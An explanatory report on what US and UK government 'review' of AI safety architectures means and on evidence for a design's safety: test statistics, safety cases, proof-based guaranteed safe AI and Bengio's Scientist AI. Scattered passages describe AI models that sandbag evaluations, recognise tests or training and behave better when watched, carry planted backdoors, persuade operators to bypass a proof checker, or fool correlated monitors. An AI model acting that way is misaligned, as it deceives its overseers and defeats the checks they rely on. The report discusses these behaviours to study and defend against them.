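# How NIST, OSTP, DARPA and DSIT review new AI safety architectures

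## The four bodies and what official review can mean

A safety architecture is a plan of an artificial intelligence (AI) system's parts and how they fit together, intended to make the system safe. The term refers to the plan, not to a trained model that follows it or a test of such a model. Large AI companies produce these designs, and so do university groups, small firms and people working alone. Some of those outside the large companies want a government to review their designs and give a verdict.

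Four government bodies are obvious places to ask for a review of a new AI safety architecture. Three are American: the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). The other is Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). All four deal with AI and take in outside ideas, but none has a standing procedure for approving safety architectures. They do narrower things, such as collecting comments, testing models and paying for research, all of which people call "review".

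### Two examples of a safety architecture

One design puts a proof checker between a language model and the equipment it controls. Suppose a company wants a language model, a program that generates text and can also operate other software, to control the valves of a chemical plant. Engineers write a mathematical description of the plant and, in a formal language, a rule that every action must satisfy, such as keeping the pressure in a tank below a limit. The language model proposes an action and supplies a proof that the action satisfies the rule if the plant behaves as described. The proof checker, a small program that verifies each logical step, accepts or rejects the proof. If it accepts, the action goes to the valves. If it rejects, the system takes a fallback action that the engineers chose in advance, such as a controlled shutdown. The company doesn't have to trust the language model,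 but it does have to trust the checker, the rule and the description of the plant. If the description assumes sound pipes and one is corroded, even a valid proof doesn't guarantee that the action satisfies the rule.

A quite different design is a predictor without goals of its own, which only estimates how probable a statement is, given the evidence. Operators could use it to guard another AI system by asking for the probability that a proposed action would cause serious harm and blocking the action if that probability exceeds a threshold. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, has argued for a design like this, called Scientist AI. The argument for its safety is that a system without goals has no reason to mislead people or resist shutdown. One objection is that training might not produce a system without goals. Another is that if somebody connects the predictor to software that picks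 actions by their predicted results, the combined system would pursue goals.

Either description fits on a page and includes no trained model, code or measurements, so an official who receives one can read it but has nothing to run.

### What the four bodies can do

NIST is the national standards laboratory of the United States and "a non-regulatory agency within the U.S. Commerce Department" (NIST, *Our Leadership Team*). Its director, Arvind Raman, answers to the Commerce Secretary; NIST announced his confirmation by the Senate in May 2026. NIST can test AI systems, and *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes one such effort, which grades models on exclusive data. NIST can also publish guidance, which most organisations are free to ignore, and fund some outside research. It cannot order a company to do anything, but others can make its guidance mandatory. NIST's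 Cybersecurity Framework, a guide to managing the risk of computer attacks, is voluntary for most organisations, but according to NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a presidential order made it mandatory for federal agencies, and some companies require it of their customers or suppliers.

The part of NIST that matters most for AI safety has had three names. Under President Biden it was the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a change that NIST (2025) recorded in that month's announcements. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with the federal government's switch from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence", a term that some experts find more aspirational than accurate, as Terrill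 (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, reported. For simplicity, CAISI here means the American centre at any date. (Canada's AI Safety Institute happens to use the same initials.)

When CAISI was renamed in 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce said the center would continue to operate within NIST. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research. CAISI makes voluntary agreements with private developers and evaluators and leads unclassified evaluations, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", so its remit suits companies with commercial models better than researchers who have only a proposed design.

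OSTP is much smaller, an office of advisers inside the Executive Office of the President. Congress created it in 1976 to give the president scientific and technological "analysis and judgment", as Blevins (2023) explained in *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* for the Congressional Research Service. The president nominates its director, subject to Senate confirmation. OSTP staff coordinate science policy across the agencies and help the White House budget office review their research spending each year. Congress gave OSTP $7.96 million for the 2023 financial year, which pays for advisers rather than laboratories or research grants. The office can therefore influence where other agencies' money goes but has almost none to hand out, and it has no general power to compel companies. One of its functions in the U.S. Code (2011) is to "identify and assess emerging and future areas"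 in which science and technology could help with national problems, but this duty applies to fields of work and gives no individual inventor a right to an assessment.

The separation between OSTP and CAISI has recently become less clear. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would answer to OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, and to the National Cyber Director. In November the Associated Press, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), cited two former officials who described a request that CAISI report informally to a White House office. If the arrangement lasts, OSTP, which has no laboratory, will have a say over testing.

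DARPA is part of the Department of Defense. The US government founded it in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, and its director answers to the Secretary of Defense through the under secretary for research and engineering. It exists to fund research that may well fail. It has no laboratories of its own. Programme managers, who serve for a few years at a time, pick a technical problem, publish a solicitation (a public notice that invites funding proposals under stated criteria) and choose universities and companies to do the work. They can also pay a separate team to test what the researchers build. DARPA's authority over the people it funds comes from the agreements they sign, and it has no authority over anyone else's AI system.

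Unlike the three American bodies, DSIT is a full government ministry, headed by a Secretary of State who sits in the cabinet and answers to Parliament. It funds research, much of it through the national funding agency, UK Research and Innovation, and advises the rest of government on technology. Its ministers can bring bills to Parliament and make regulations where an existing Act allows, so it comes closest of the four to having the power to compel. Ministers exercise that power through legislation, and an official's opinion of one design would not trigger it.

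The AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a research body within DSIT, not a regulator. It tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and supports outside research. AISI's *The Alignment Project* describes a fund of over £27 million, with public and private backers, for work on making AI systems act as people intend. Grants run up to £1 million and occasionally higher.

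### Six meanings of "review"

When a proposer reports that an agency has "reviewed" a design, any of six events could lie behind the word.

| Event | Who does it | What they examine | What the proposer gets back | What the proposer may truthfully say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt of a comment | Agency staff | Whether the comment answers the notice and holds anything useful for the agency's own project | A receipt, and often a public posting | "We sent the agency a comment on this date." |
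| Technical testing | CAISI, AISI or another laboratory | The behaviour of one working system | Results, which may stay private | "This version got these results on these tests." |
| Merit review for funding | Officials and outside experts at a funder such as DARPA | A written plan, usually with the team and the cost | Money or a refusal | "The agency funded this research." |
| Adoption into guidance | The staff who draft the guidance | Whether an idea would help many users | A passage in a public document, perhaps without credit | "The guidance recommends this practice." |
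| Conformity assessment | The supplier, the buyer, an independent body or the government | A product or process, against the requirements of a named standard | A declaration, a certificate or a finding of failure | "This body found that this product meets this standard." |
| Endorsement | An official with authority to speak for the agency | Whatever the official thinks relevant | A public statement of approval | The words of the statement and no more |

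Agencies usually receive comments in response to a request for information (RFI), a public notice asking for views or facts. CAISI issued one on the security of AI agents in January 2026, and *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026), from the standards body ANSI, explained that the answers would inform later work on voluntary guidelines. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) likewise invited people to respond "to shape the Initiative". In both cases the agency is gathering material for its own project, and neither text says the agency will tell commenters whether their ideas are good.

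A federal regulation, *Use of results or reports* in eCFR, the government's online edition of its rules, provides that NIST's test results apply "only to a particular device or specimen at the time of its test". A customer may not use them to suggest that similar items would do as well, or that NIST guarantees how the tested item will perform later. The rule was plainly written with measuring instruments in mind, and how it applies to a CAISI evaluation may be a question for lawyers, but the same reasoning holds for AI systems. An architecture is a plan, so the specimen can only be a particular system built from it. A test of one language model behind one proof checker shows how that combination behaved on those tasks. If the developer then swaps the model or rewrites the safety rule, the result no longer describes the current system.

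CAISI's focus on demonstrable risks further narrows what its review can establish about a safety architecture. An evaluation might find that a model gives an attacker little help with a biological weapon. That finding would be useful, but it would not show whether the safety architecture was the reason or the model was simply poor at biology.

Merit review, by contrast, takes place before most of the work. Reviewers must guess from a plan whether the research is worth the money, so their approval is a forecast about the project. A refusal is just as hard to interpret, because the proposal may have been weak, it may have been good but outside the call's scope, or the money may have run out.

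Adoption into guidance sounds weightier, and it may be the most valuable outcome for an idea with wide uses. NIST developed its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to handling the risks of AI, through an RFI, several public drafts and a series of workshops (NIST, 2025), so outsiders had real opportunities to contribute. But adoption does not give a design a standard to pass. Choi (2025), in *NIST’s Software UnStandards*, argues that NIST's recent risk frameworks "disavow concrete metrics or outcomes", and traces this to the reversal of the agency's attempts to set federal software standards in the 1970s and 1980s. NIST defends its approach, at least in the Cybersecurity Framework, where it describes high-level outcomes and lets each organisation decide how to achieve them because a prescribed process is "inherently limiting". Despite their apparent disagreement, Choi and NIST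 both accept that the frameworks contain no threshold that a given design could meet.

Conformity assessment has a threshold. NIST's *Conformity Assessment Basics* defines it as a demonstration that a product, process, system, person or body fulfils specified requirements, and NIST's *Conformity Assessment* notes that the outcome can be negative. The type of assessment depends on who does the checking. A manufacturer may declare that its own product conforms. Certification requires a third party, and accreditation requires another outside body to attest that the certifier is competent, as Standards Portal's *Conformity Assessment Approaches* sets out. All of these depend on a standard that contains requirements, so even a well-designed architecture cannot be assessed this way if no published standard applies to it.

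NIST's rules almost entirely exclude endorsement. Under the regulation in eCFR, NIST "does not approve, recommend, or endorse any proprietary product or proprietary material", and advertising may not imply otherwise. Being named in a NIST publication does not count as an endorsement, and NIST discourages suppliers from announcing that it is a customer. The regulation may not cover a design that a university publishes for anyone to use, since such a design is arguably not a proprietary product. Even so, NIST has no office where a researcher with an open design could apply for endorsement.

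Cryptography shows what such a procedure could look like. NIST has run open competitions for cryptographic designs. In one, specialists spent years publicly attacking fifteen candidate ciphers, and in 2000 NIST chose one by two Belgian researchers, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, as the basis of the Advanced Encryption Standard. Accredited laboratories now test cryptographic products against NIST's standards, and NIST validates the results. NIST could give an outsider's design something close to a verdict because every entrant submitted an exact specification and working code, and experts broadly agreed on what would count as breaking a cipher. There is no comparable competition for AI safety architectures.

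### Three cases

Suppose a researcher sends NIST a twenty-page description of the proof-checking design in answer to an RFI. The comment appears on the public docket, the notice's open file of documents on a government website. At that point NIST has only received a comment, and the researcher can say so and point people to the posting. "Reviewed by NIST" would mislead even if a staff member had read every page carefully, because most readers will take it to mean that somebody judged the design and found it sound.

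If NIST later publishes guidance that recommends formal proofs for high-risk actions, a researcher's comment proposing them may have influenced it, but other commenters may have proposed the same thing, and the drafters may have had it in mind from the start. Unless the document credits the comment, the researcher can safely say only that the guidance recommends a practice the comment had also proposed. NIST sometimes promises to do more than receive comments. It accepts comments on the Playbook for its AI framework at any time and undertakes to review and integrate them twice a year. Even there, "review" means that staff look through the comments for material they can use in the Playbook.

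A DARPA grant for the same design would cause a different confusion. Suppose the reviewers liked the plan, the agency funded it, and the team agreed that the language model should find a valid proof within one second for 90 per cent of the safe actions open to it. After two years it manages 40 per cent. Missing the target might not breach the agreement, because a grant supports research and does not buy a finished product. It would have been false to call the design "DARPA-approved" even on the day of the award. "DARPA funded this research" would still be true, but a firm that told investors this and left out the 40 per cent result would be misleading them.

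The miss is also weaker evidence against the architecture than it looks, because its meaning depends on which target the team missed. The checker may have stopped every dangerous action while the model was slow to find proofs, in which case the design was safe but not yet useful. Or the checker may have passed some dangerous actions because the engineers had described the plant wrongly. That would be far worse, and nobody could tell from the 40 per cent figure. Even if the team had hit every target, DARPA would have had a good test result for one prototype in one setting, which is still short of an endorsement of the design.

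The last case is a product that its maker advertises as "NIST compliant" when the NIST document is a voluntary framework. Companies kept asking the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, whether complying with NIST's Cybersecurity Framework would satisfy it. FTC staff answered in 2016 that the framework is neither a standard nor a checklist and contains no specific requirements, so "there’s really no such thing as 'complying with the Framework.'" The presidential order requires federal agencies to use the framework, but they still have no list of requirements to satisfy.

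The maker also cannot get NIST to back up the advertisement. NIST says it "does not offer certifications or endorsements" of products, implementations or services related to its Cybersecurity Framework, and that it has no plans for a conformity assessment programme. In an older set of answers, NIST encouraged the private sector to determine its own conformity assessment needs, so a private firm may well sell an assessment based on the framework. The resulting certificate is that firm's opinion, based on its own criteria, and the advertisement ought to name the firm.

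Those statements concern cybersecurity, but a claim of compliance with the AI Risk Management Framework has the same problem. That framework is also voluntary, and NIST says organisations may use "as many – or as few" of the Playbook's suggestions as apply to them. Two companies could both say they follow the Playbook and share almost no practices. The general rule against implying that NIST approves a proprietary product applies whichever framework an advertisement cites. A company that invented a NIST certificate would also risk action by the FTC, which enforces rules against deceptive business practices. A product's maker can truthfully say that it used the AI framework to organise its work on risk, list the parts it used, and say who, if anyone, checked.

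## What would count as evidence that a new architecture is safe

Evidence that a new safety architecture works can come from tests of a system built from it, a safety case, or a mathematical proof about it. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. These overlap because a safety case can cite tests and proofs, and a proof about a machine depends on measurements of it. Testing requires a working system, but a proof or the outline of a safety case can start from a description.

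### Test results

Suppose engineers build the chemical-plant system, with its language model and proof checker, and run it 3,000 times in a simulator. No dangerous action reaches the valves. The failure rate may still be above zero, because a system that fails rarely can pass by luck. If every run has the same chance p of failure, and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

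(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. A system with that failure rate would pass the test about one time in twenty, and it would fail about 1,000 times in a million uses. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million clean runs. A single failure among the 3,000 runs would raise the bound to about 1 in 630.

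A test record with no failures can leave considerable uncertainty about the failure rate. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) suggests that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without its test driver intervening, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But a car that failed once per million miles on average would have a 37 per cent chance of covering that distance without a failure, and the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate after such a test is three per million miles.

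The calculation also assumes that test conditions resemble those in use. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them, in which case the million test miles would no longer reflect real driving conditions. The calculation further assumes that the runs are independent. If the 3,000 runs are really thirty scenarios with the wording changed, they provide little more evidence than thirty trials, and the bound is close to 10 per cent.

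Attackers deliberately break the assumption that a model will face questions like those it was tested on. Testers examined ChatGPT for several months before its release, and users got round its safety precautions within a day. A failure rate of one in a billion on ordinary questions offers little protection if somebody can find a question that causes a failure and send it repeatedly. In the worst case, whoever trained the model has planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, and cryptographic methods can make that trigger extremely hard to find by testing.

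If the system recognises tests and behaves better because of it, the 3,000 clean runs bound its failure rate only when it detects a test. The rate at other times could be anything. DARPA's *AI Forge*, a guide for university researchers, gives this behaviour as one reason current benchmarks do not credibly predict how AI agents will perform in real use.

A model might detect a test from its own internal activity as well as from the test's wording. Researchers at LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025, disturbed the internal activity of existing language models while the models processed a chosen sentence. The models could identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Given examples, they could also learn to distinguish two kinds of disturbance, one of which developers have used during training. The researchers discuss whether a model could use such a signal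 to detect that it is in training. The experiment shows an ability that might make this possible, but it does not show that models do it.

A good architecture helps engineers learn more from the same number of trials, because they know how the system's parts fit together. Suppose two monitors each miss fewer than 1 in 1,000 dangerous actions. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same action less than once in a million. But if both monitors run on the same language model, a trick that fools one will probably fool the other, and the rate at which both miss could stay near 1 in 1,000. Most of the improvement comes from assuming independence, so that assumption needs its own evidence.

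Tests are much better at showing danger than safety. One confirmed failure proves that the system can fail, and engineers can then study how it failed.

### Safety cases

A safety case starts with a claim, uses an argument to break it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence to each. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long worked this way. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced in August 2024 that it would sketch safety cases for AI models more advanced than any that existed then. *Safety cases at AISI* ties each case to a particular training or deployment context, so a case for a model on an isolated computer would not carry over to the same model with internet access.

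AISI's first template, which its list of posts dates to November 2024, is for arguing that a system lacks offensive cyber capabilities. A much simplified case based on it might claim that a model cannot give an amateur serious help in breaking into a company's network. The argument would be that a break-in requires finding a weakness in software and writing code to exploit it, and that a model that fails easy versions of both tasks would fail the real ones. The evidence would be the model's scores on the easy versions, obtained by testers who tried hard to get its best performance.

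A critic can dispute any of those steps. The model might be dangerous even if it scores below the chosen threshold, or it might be "sandbagging" (doing badly on purpose). The AI Security Institute acknowledges both doubts and expects them to matter more as models become more capable.

An argument of this kind shows a system to be safe because it is weak, whereas the designer of an architecture usually wants to show that the design prevents harm a capable model could otherwise cause. For the chemical plant, the main claim might be that no action by the system will push the tank's pressure above its limit. The argument would need at least these parts:

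| Smaller claim | Possible evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Every command to the valves passes through the checker | Wiring diagrams, and a hired team's failed attempts to find another route | A maintenance port that nobody listed |
| The checker accepts only valid proofs | A proof that the checker's own code is correct | A hardware fault |
| The description of the plant matches the plant | Pressure readings set against predicted ones | A corroded pipe |
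| The fallback shutdown is safe | Trials of the shutdown from many starting points | A reaction that becomes dangerous when it stops halfway |

A reviewer who is 95 per cent sure of each row could have as much as 20 per cent doubt about the whole, even if no row is missing. One probably is missing, because the AI Security Institute expects that even arguments based on safeguards will usually rely on some claim about what the system cannot do. Here, somebody would have to argue that the language model cannot persuade an operator to bypass the checker.

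A safety case is useful because it gives critics something specific to challenge. *Safety Cases Explained* gives the example of a reviewer who notices that a safeguard fails under some assumption, so the developer can revise the case. But the format doesn't make up for missing knowledge. The AI Security Institute has said that "we can’t yet write full and correct safety cases" for frontier AI, and it lists how to specify the main claim among the open questions.

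Safety cases are hard to apply to AI partly because engineers developed them for a different kind of machine. According to *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (2026), traditional safety cases rely on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing, but an AI system's risks can change with further training, new tools or a new setting. The paper proposes reusable templates for AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) instead uses established practice in safety-critical engineering to rethink AI safety cases, including AISI's. These often focus on catastrophic risks.

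The AI Security Institute (AISI) thinks it is worth writing detailed sketches before anyone knows all the details. It argues that people can find holes in a detailed sketch more easily than in a high-level argument, even if the sketch involves a good deal of guesswork. This suits an outsider with an unbuilt design, who can list the design's claims in a table, leave the evidence column blank where there is no evidence yet, and let reviewers look for missing claims. Finding a problem such as an overlooked maintenance port takes very little effort at this stage.

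### Mathematical proof and "guaranteed safe AI"

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, whose seventeen authors include Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, proposes putting proofs or similar guarantees at the centre of AI safety. It argues against relying on tests alone for the reasons given above, that testers can miss serious failures and that the conditions of use can change. It cites bridges as evidence for the value of theory. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better understanding of engineering later cut the rate to below 0.4 per cent per decade.

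A guaranteed safe AI system needs a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks that, if the world model is right, the AI or each of its outputs satisfies the specification, and produces a certificate that other people can check. In the chemical plant, these are the description of the plant, the rule about pressure and the proof checker.

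Ordinary software verification often doesn't need a world model, because it deals only with a program's outputs. It could prove, for example, that a system never commands a valve to open by more than 10 per cent. Proving that the tank won't burst requires a world model that relates the command to the pressure in the tank.

A safety guarantee can be weaker than an absolute proof. Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, where the proof is short enough for a person to read and check. Improvised testing is level 1. For strong guarantees, they want at least level 8, where the verifier can quantify how much of the range of possible situations it has covered. Level 9 gives a reliable upper limit on the chance of failure. The AI can remain a black box, since the verifier only has to check the result. A few hundred lines of human-written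 code can check a formal proof, which is far easier than finding one.

### How much a conditional guarantee is worth

Because the proof holds only relative to the world model, the total chance of harm has two parts, harm that happens although the model is correct and harm that happens when it is wrong. The second part can't be larger than the chance that the model is wrong. So:

chance of harm ≤ chance of harm if the model is correct + chance that the model is wrong

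Suppose the verifier shows that the chance of a burst tank is at most 0.0001 if the description of the plant is correct, and the engineers think there is a 0.02 chance that the description is wrong in some way that matters. The chance of a burst tank is then at most 0.0001 + 0.02 = 0.0201, or about 2 per cent. It may be much lower, because many errors in the description would do no harm. Another year of work on the proof could lower the bound only from 2.01 to 2 per cent, while a week spent inspecting pipes might lower it far more.

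Both figures cover only the harms in the specification. If the engineers wrote a rule about pressure but forgot about toxic fumes, the proof does not limit the chance that fumes will leak.

The model's errors also accumulate over time. In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues consider a system that acts over n steps, using a world model whose chance of being wrong at each step is at most ε. If the verifier has proved the system safe relative to the model, the chance that it stays safe in reality is at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at 1 in 10,000, this lower bound falls to about 90 per cent after 1,000 steps, which take less than seventeen hours at one step a minute.

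The engineers must estimate ε, most obviously by comparing the model's predictions with the real plant's behaviour. By the 3/n rule, showing that ε is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 comparisons under realistic conditions with no mismatches. The proof therefore moves much of the testing problem from the AI to the plant. This is progress, because a plant, unlike a language model, cannot recognise a test and change its behaviour.

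### Is guaranteed safe AI feasible?

The broadest objection that Dalrymple and colleagues discuss to their own proposal is that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. They reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee weakens where knowledge is poor. They also argue that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that can predict the world well enough to carry out complicated plans reliably, which would mean that sufficiently accurate models are possible. They add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that these are at least written down in a world model.

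The point about written assumptions is the strongest of these. The argument from dangerous AI does not fully support its conclusion, because an AI's ability to predict the world would not give people a model they could read, check and use in a proof. It is quite possible that accurate models exist only inside systems that nobody understands.

People are especially hard to model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* says it may be impossible to build a model of human behaviour that is both understandable and highly accurate. It suggests listing a range of things a person might do and requiring the verifier to show that the system is safe for all of them. This avoids having to predict the operator, but if the range includes an operator who ignores every alarm, the verifier may reject nearly everything useful the system could do.

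The specification can also be hard to write. Keeping pressure below a number is easy to express in mathematics, but "never give harmful advice" is not. People disagree about what harm is, and whether advice does harm can depend on many facts about the person who gets it. Designers could substitute something easier to measure, but a capable system may find ways to satisfy the substitute while still causing harm. Proponents reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need some formal statement of what the system should do, that AI could help to write and criticise specifications, and that narrower tasks are worth doing now, such as building a DNA synthesis machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

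Finding proofs is also laborious, and even for simple software it has required scarce specialists. The 2024 paper proposes training AI systems to find the proofs and using a small trusted program to check them. Better AI would ease this problem more than the others, because even a correct proof doesn't show that a system is safe if it relies on an inaccurate model of that system. For example, attackers have already broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware.

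For that reason the proposal includes precautions outside the proof. Engineers can monitor the system for signs that the world model is wrong and switch to a trusted backup if they find any. They can also verify the system for a limited period and require a new check before it continues. In the plant, if they verified one hour at a time, errors could build up over at most sixty actions.

### Scientist AI

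The main safety argument for Bengio's Scientist AI, the predictor without goals, rests on how the system learns. Bengio has compared it to a psychologist, who "can study a sociopath without acting like one". The original proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), suggested using Scientist AI to speed up research and to guard other AI systems.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the technical argument, which starts with labelling the training data. Direct measurements, outputs of computations and proven statements are labelled as facts. Almost everything else is labelled as a record that somebody said something. In one of the paper's examples, the Flat Earth Society claims that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. The predictor learns that the society made the claim and treats the claim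 itself as a hypothesis, to which it should give almost no probability.

The predictor then learns to approximate a Bayesian posterior. In principle, this means starting with a very wide range of explanations of the world, favouring simpler ones, and giving more weight to those that fit the data better. Exact calculation is impossible at this scale, so a neural network estimates the answers. A second component, the Explainer, can generate intermediate statements that bear on a question, and the predictor estimates the probability of each one. People can read those statements afterwards.

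The most important rule is that training must never reward a prediction for its effects on the world. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail might frighten customers into withdrawing their money and so cause the failure. If developers scored the predictor on how its published forecasts turned out, training could favour forecasts that make themselves true. Scientist AI instead learns from a fixed set of data. Developers may record the bank's failure as a fact in the data for a later version, but they must not use it to choose between versions of the current one.

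Separate code uses the predictor to estimate how likely a specified harm is with and without the system's answer, and withholds the answer if the difference in log-odds is too large. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If an answer would raise the chance of harm from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, the log-odds would rise by about 0.69, and a limit of 0.5 would block it.

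Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if, even behind this guardrail, using it would raise the risk of the specified harm above a limit set by the designers. Their central theorem bounds the chance that training produces one:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Randomly initialised predictors are grouped by how well they score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. In a hypothetical case where R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

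The proof takes only a few lines given the assumptions, so the argument depends on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, the predictor guards a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users, with 100 critical moments for each. To allow this, the predictor would have to make 10,000 errors in the dangerous direction. If each error had an independent 1 per cent chance, the chance of all of them occurring would be 10 to the power of minus 20,000. They say C should also be small because training does not reward causing harm, and so should not favour the dangerous predictors.

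The paper presents its chatbot figure only as an illustration. The figure is so small because it assumes that errors are independent, an assumption the theorem does not make. A predictor that consistently underrates slow psychological harm could make all 10,000 errors for the same reason. The main question is how common such predictors are, and the independence calculation does not measure that.

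Nobody can calculate C or R directly in practice. Bengio and colleagues propose training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar scores. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but the claim could still be false if the search found none. Even if none of 3,000 randomly chosen predictors were dangerous, the 3/n rule would only show that the share of dangerous predictors is probably below 1 in 1,000.

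The theorem also gives no protection against a hazard that the training data do not reveal, because it measures danger by the ideal Bayesian posterior. It does not cover deliberate misuse, uncoordinated honest mistakes or the safety of agents built on top of the predictor. The designers must separately show that many answers, each acceptable alone, don't add up to serious harm. The predictor might also encode beliefs that it cannot express in words, and reading the Explainer's statements would not reveal them.

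LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) fairly describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. Its description of Scientist AI as "the ideal solution" for monitoring frontier systems is less careful, because this is a performance claim that would need test results.

By late 2026 the evidence for Scientist AI was still mostly theoretical. The July 2026 paper gives requirements for the data-labelling step but no finished algorithm, and leaves testing of the main assumptions to future work. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chipmaker NVIDIA for training and evaluating core components at scale. According to Be Giant's November 2026 magazine article *How to keep AI in check?*, the first working products are due to be demonstrated in 2027. LawZero's experiment on disturbed language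 models used existing Llama, Olmo and Qwen models, so its results are not evidence that Scientist AI works.

Better evidence may arrive soon, because LawZero's immediate aim is fairly modest. It wants a guardrail that attaches to other companies' models, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. Testers could measure how many harmful actions the guardrail blocks and how many harmless ones it blocks by mistake. Good results would support using it as a filter, but they would not show that the predictor has no hidden goals, because a predictor with hidden goals might also filter well.

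### Paper designs and small prototypes

Testers can't run a paper design, so the natural next step is to build a small prototype. The prototype may lack an ability that the most important failure depends on, because, as *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* warns, the capabilities of modern AI emerge unpredictably from training. For example, a small model that can't recognise a test will behave the same whether or not anyone is testing it, so its clean record would be poor evidence about a larger model that can recognise one.

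A prototype can also lack the feature that is supposed to make the design safe. Scientist AI is not meant to start from an ordinary language model, because such models learn by imitating people and may pick up human drives. Starting from one would be much cheaper, and Bengio and colleagues say that such experiments could provide evidence about the approach. But if the prototype behaved badly, the cause might be the language model it started from. Good behavior would be encouraging, but the experiment would not have tested the training method from the beginning.

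Some safety claims are more likely than others to hold as a system is scaled up. If the plant's checker accepts only valid proofs from a small language model, it will accept only valid proofs from a large one, because it applies the same rules to both. But a more capable model might persuade an operator to bypass the checker even if a weaker one couldn't, so engineers would have to test for this again with each more capable model. Most of the argument for Scientist AI is of this second kind, because it concerns what training will produce in a system nobody has built at full size. Prototypes of increasing size could show whether the predictor becomes more or less honest as it grows, although the trend might not continue at the next size.

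## Guidance and standards, and how outside comments shape them

An engineer with test results, a safety case or a proof still needs to know how much evidence is enough. If an official answer ever appears, it will probably be in guidance or a technical standard. Outsiders can comment on many of these documents while officials and committees are still drafting them.

### How NIST writes guidance

NIST often begins with a request for information. Its staff then write a draft, post it online and accept comments until a closing date. They revise the draft, sometimes post a second one for further comment, and publish a final version. Comment periods vary. In November 2026 NIST gave readers 39 days to comment on *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), a guide to attacks on AI systems by Apostol Vassilev, Maia Hamin and three others. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven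 Uplift* (2026), another draft that month was open for comment for 90 days.

When a US agency writes a binding regulation, it must respond to the significant points that commenters raise, and a court can strike the regulation down if it doesn't. This duty does not cover voluntary guidance, so NIST can leave a comment on its guidance unanswered or a draft unfinished.

NIST developed the AI Risk Management Framework on an order from Congress. It asked for information in July 2021 and published the final text in January 2023. The framework divides managing AI risk into four functions. "Govern" covers who in an organisation is responsible for what. "Map" means working out what a system is for and whom it could harm. "Measure" means testing for those harms and tracking them, and "Manage" means deciding what to do about them.

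At the chemical plant, the company would name somebody with the power to shut the system down, list the ways a valve command could hurt people, run the simulator trials, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It could do all this with or without a proof checker. The framework guides how an organisation makes decisions and leaves the system's design to the engineers.

In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, a companion document that applies the framework to one technology or sector. A year later the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called on NIST to revise the framework and remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. NIST's *Super intelligence* page, last updated in September 2026, still lists the framework, along with a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure. That profile could be more useful to the plant's engineers than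 the framework, because the US government counts the chemical industry as critical infrastructure and advice for a few sectors can be more specific.

### The AI 800 series

NIST's AI 800 series is more technical than the framework. Its first five documents cover quite different subjects.

| Document | Subject | Stage reached | Main focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800-1 | Misuse of powerful models | Second draft, January 2025 | Organisations that develop models |
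| 800-2 | Automated benchmark tests | First draft, open for comment until 31 March 2026 | Language models, with some advice on agents |
| 800-3 | Statistics for benchmark results | Complete, February 2026 | Test scores |
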